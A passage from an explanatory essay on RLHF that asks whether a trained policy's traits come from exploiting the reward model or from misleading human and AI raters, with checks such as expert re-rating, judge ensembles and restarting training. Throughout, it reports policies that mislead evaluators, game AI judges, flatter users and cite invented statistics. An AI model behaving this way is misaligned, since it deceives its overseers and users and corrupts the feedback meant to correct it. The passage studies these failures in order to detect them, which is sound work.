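The critique makes the experiment poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading answers. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and its result matters for the refresh regardless of how the policies became misleading. The evaluators could read the whole passage and still accepted most of the wrong answers from the trained story policies. If people like them had supplied the new comparisons, they would probably have rewarded much of the misleading style again.

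#### Finding out whether raters were misled

The standard check is to have better-informed people judge some of the same pairs. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) similarly recommends having several researchers re-rate summaries from Ziegler's work that paid raters had already judged. Using several researchers shows whether a disagreement with the raters is just one person's opinion. Varying the conditions separately is even more informative. Some raters could get thirty minutes instead of three, and others could get the verified answer. If raters stop choosing the trait when they have more time, they were choosing it because they were rushed.

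More raters of the same kind may not help. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found this problem with AI judges that had no reference answers. Training against such a judge made wrong answers more convincing. A panel of three judges from different model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree. But when a judge had to commit to its own answer first, it rejected almost all of them. The same check is easy to try with human raters, who could write down their own answer before reading the policy's.

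When a task has known correct answers, developers can also reward a policy directly for getting them right. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a small policy trained on an AI judge's approval did not become more accurate on arithmetic word problems. The judge accepted one answer that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. When the researchers rewarded the same policy for correct answers, its accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points. This shows that the policy was able to improve and that its earlier lack of progress came from using the judge's approval as the reward.

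### When the new reward no longer favours the trait

A policy can keep a trait that is no longer rewarded. Continued training may fail to remove the trait because the policy has stopped producing alternatives, as happened in Wolf's simulations, and even a perfect reward cannot reinforce an answer that the policy never gives. In part of their misconception experiment, Sharma's team instructed a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers per misconception and had an ideal judge, which always preferred truthful answers, pick the best one. For about a quarter of the hardest misconceptions, the chosen answer was still sycophantic, presumably because none of the samples corrected the user.

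Developers can first sample many responses to each prompt and count those without the trait. If there are hardly any, they should restart training from the reference policy with the same refreshed reward model and see whether the trait disappears.

Restarting does not help if the reference policy already has the trait. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in their model before reinforcement learning began, and inferred that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed. The trait can also enter the fine-tuning data through earlier models' outputs, as happened with the references to goblins in OpenAI's models. Developers can check for this by searching the fine-tuning examples for the trait and measuring its rate in the reference policy. To confirm the cause, they would have to remove the examples that show the trait, fine-tune again and repeat the policy training.

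The copying experiment shows how much the starting model can matter. When Ziegler's team fine-tuned the model on human-written summaries before applying RLHF, it copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit posts and 30% on news, compared with 71% and 98% without that fine-tuning. Raters still preferred the policy that copied more, by 80% to 20% on Reddit and 74% to 26% on news, so the other policy's low copying rate was not evidence that they disliked copying. Similarly, a trait that remains common after a refresh may be stronger evidence about the starting model than about the raters.

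Noise in the reward model's scores is a less obvious cause. Training favours responses whose scores happen to be too high, even among familiar kinds, so praise benefits if the scores of praising answers are noisier than those of plain ones. With normally distributed noise and otherwise equal spreads, the formula from the praise example becomes

$$\text{log-odds after} = \text{log-odds before} + b \times \text{gap} + \frac{b^2\left(\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_0^2\right)}{2}$$

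where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the standard deviations of the noise for praising and plain answers. Suppose they are 0.5 and 0.3, and the average gap is zero. With $b = 4$, praise rises from 10% of answers to 29%, although raters are indifferent to it and the reward model is right on average.

Developers can test for this by training several reward models on different samples of the new comparisons and averaging their scores. If four models had independent noise, the rate in this example would fall to 13%. Real reward models share some errors, so the improvement would be smaller.

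Noise that affects all responses equally would leave the rate of praise unchanged. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders, describes a similarly harmless case in which faulty tests for programming exercises inflated the training reward but did not change accuracy on new problems. The policy also did not exploit the faulty tests more over 800 training steps.

### Does exploiting the raters count as exploitation?

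The refresh is meant to test whether a trait came from exploiting the reward model, but that question is ambiguous when raters are misled. A reward model overrates a response only relative to some standard, so developers have to decide whose judgement sets that standard.

Suppose the trait is citing invented statistics. Hurried raters choose the answer with the statistic in 60% of mixed pairs, while experts who look up the figures choose it in 20%. As with praise in the earlier example, a 60% preference will leave the trait in 36% of answers after every refresh. The reward model is accurate by the raters' standard, and the raters endorse the trait. But it overrates the trait by 1.79 by the experts' standard, and a policy trained on the experts' labels would almost never cite invented statistics.

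Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards: what developers want, what human evaluators approve, and what the trained reward model scores highly. A refresh brings the reward model closer to the evaluators' approval, but it cannot close the gap between that approval and what developers want. In the comments on *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a LessWrong post about a theoretical paper on deception in training from human feedback, one of the paper's researchers agrees that the problem would remain even if developers knew exactly how people score what they observe.

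The terms are clearest if "policy exploitation" refers only to the reward model's errors relative to the raters, and "exploiting the raters" refers to training that finds responses that mislead them. More comparisons from the same raters can correct the reward model, but correcting the raters' own mistakes requires more time, better information or different experts.

To claim that training exploited the raters, developers also have to show that training made the raters' mistakes more common. If the reference policy's invented statistics misled hurried raters just as easily, the raters had this weakness from the start, and the reward model learned it from them. Experts should therefore check the raters' judgements on responses from both the reference policy and the current policy. Wen's team made this kind of comparison, and the rise from 46.7% to 70.2% is what we should expect to see if training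 exploits raters, regardless of any objections to the training that produced it.

It is much harder to say that raters are wrong about matters of taste. An expert can show that a statistic is invented, or that a business plan described as brilliant would lose money, but not that someone was mistaken to enjoy "What a thoughtful question!" A developer who rejects the raters' preference for such a compliment is choosing a different standard, such as what users say they want a month later, and should name that standard before running the test.
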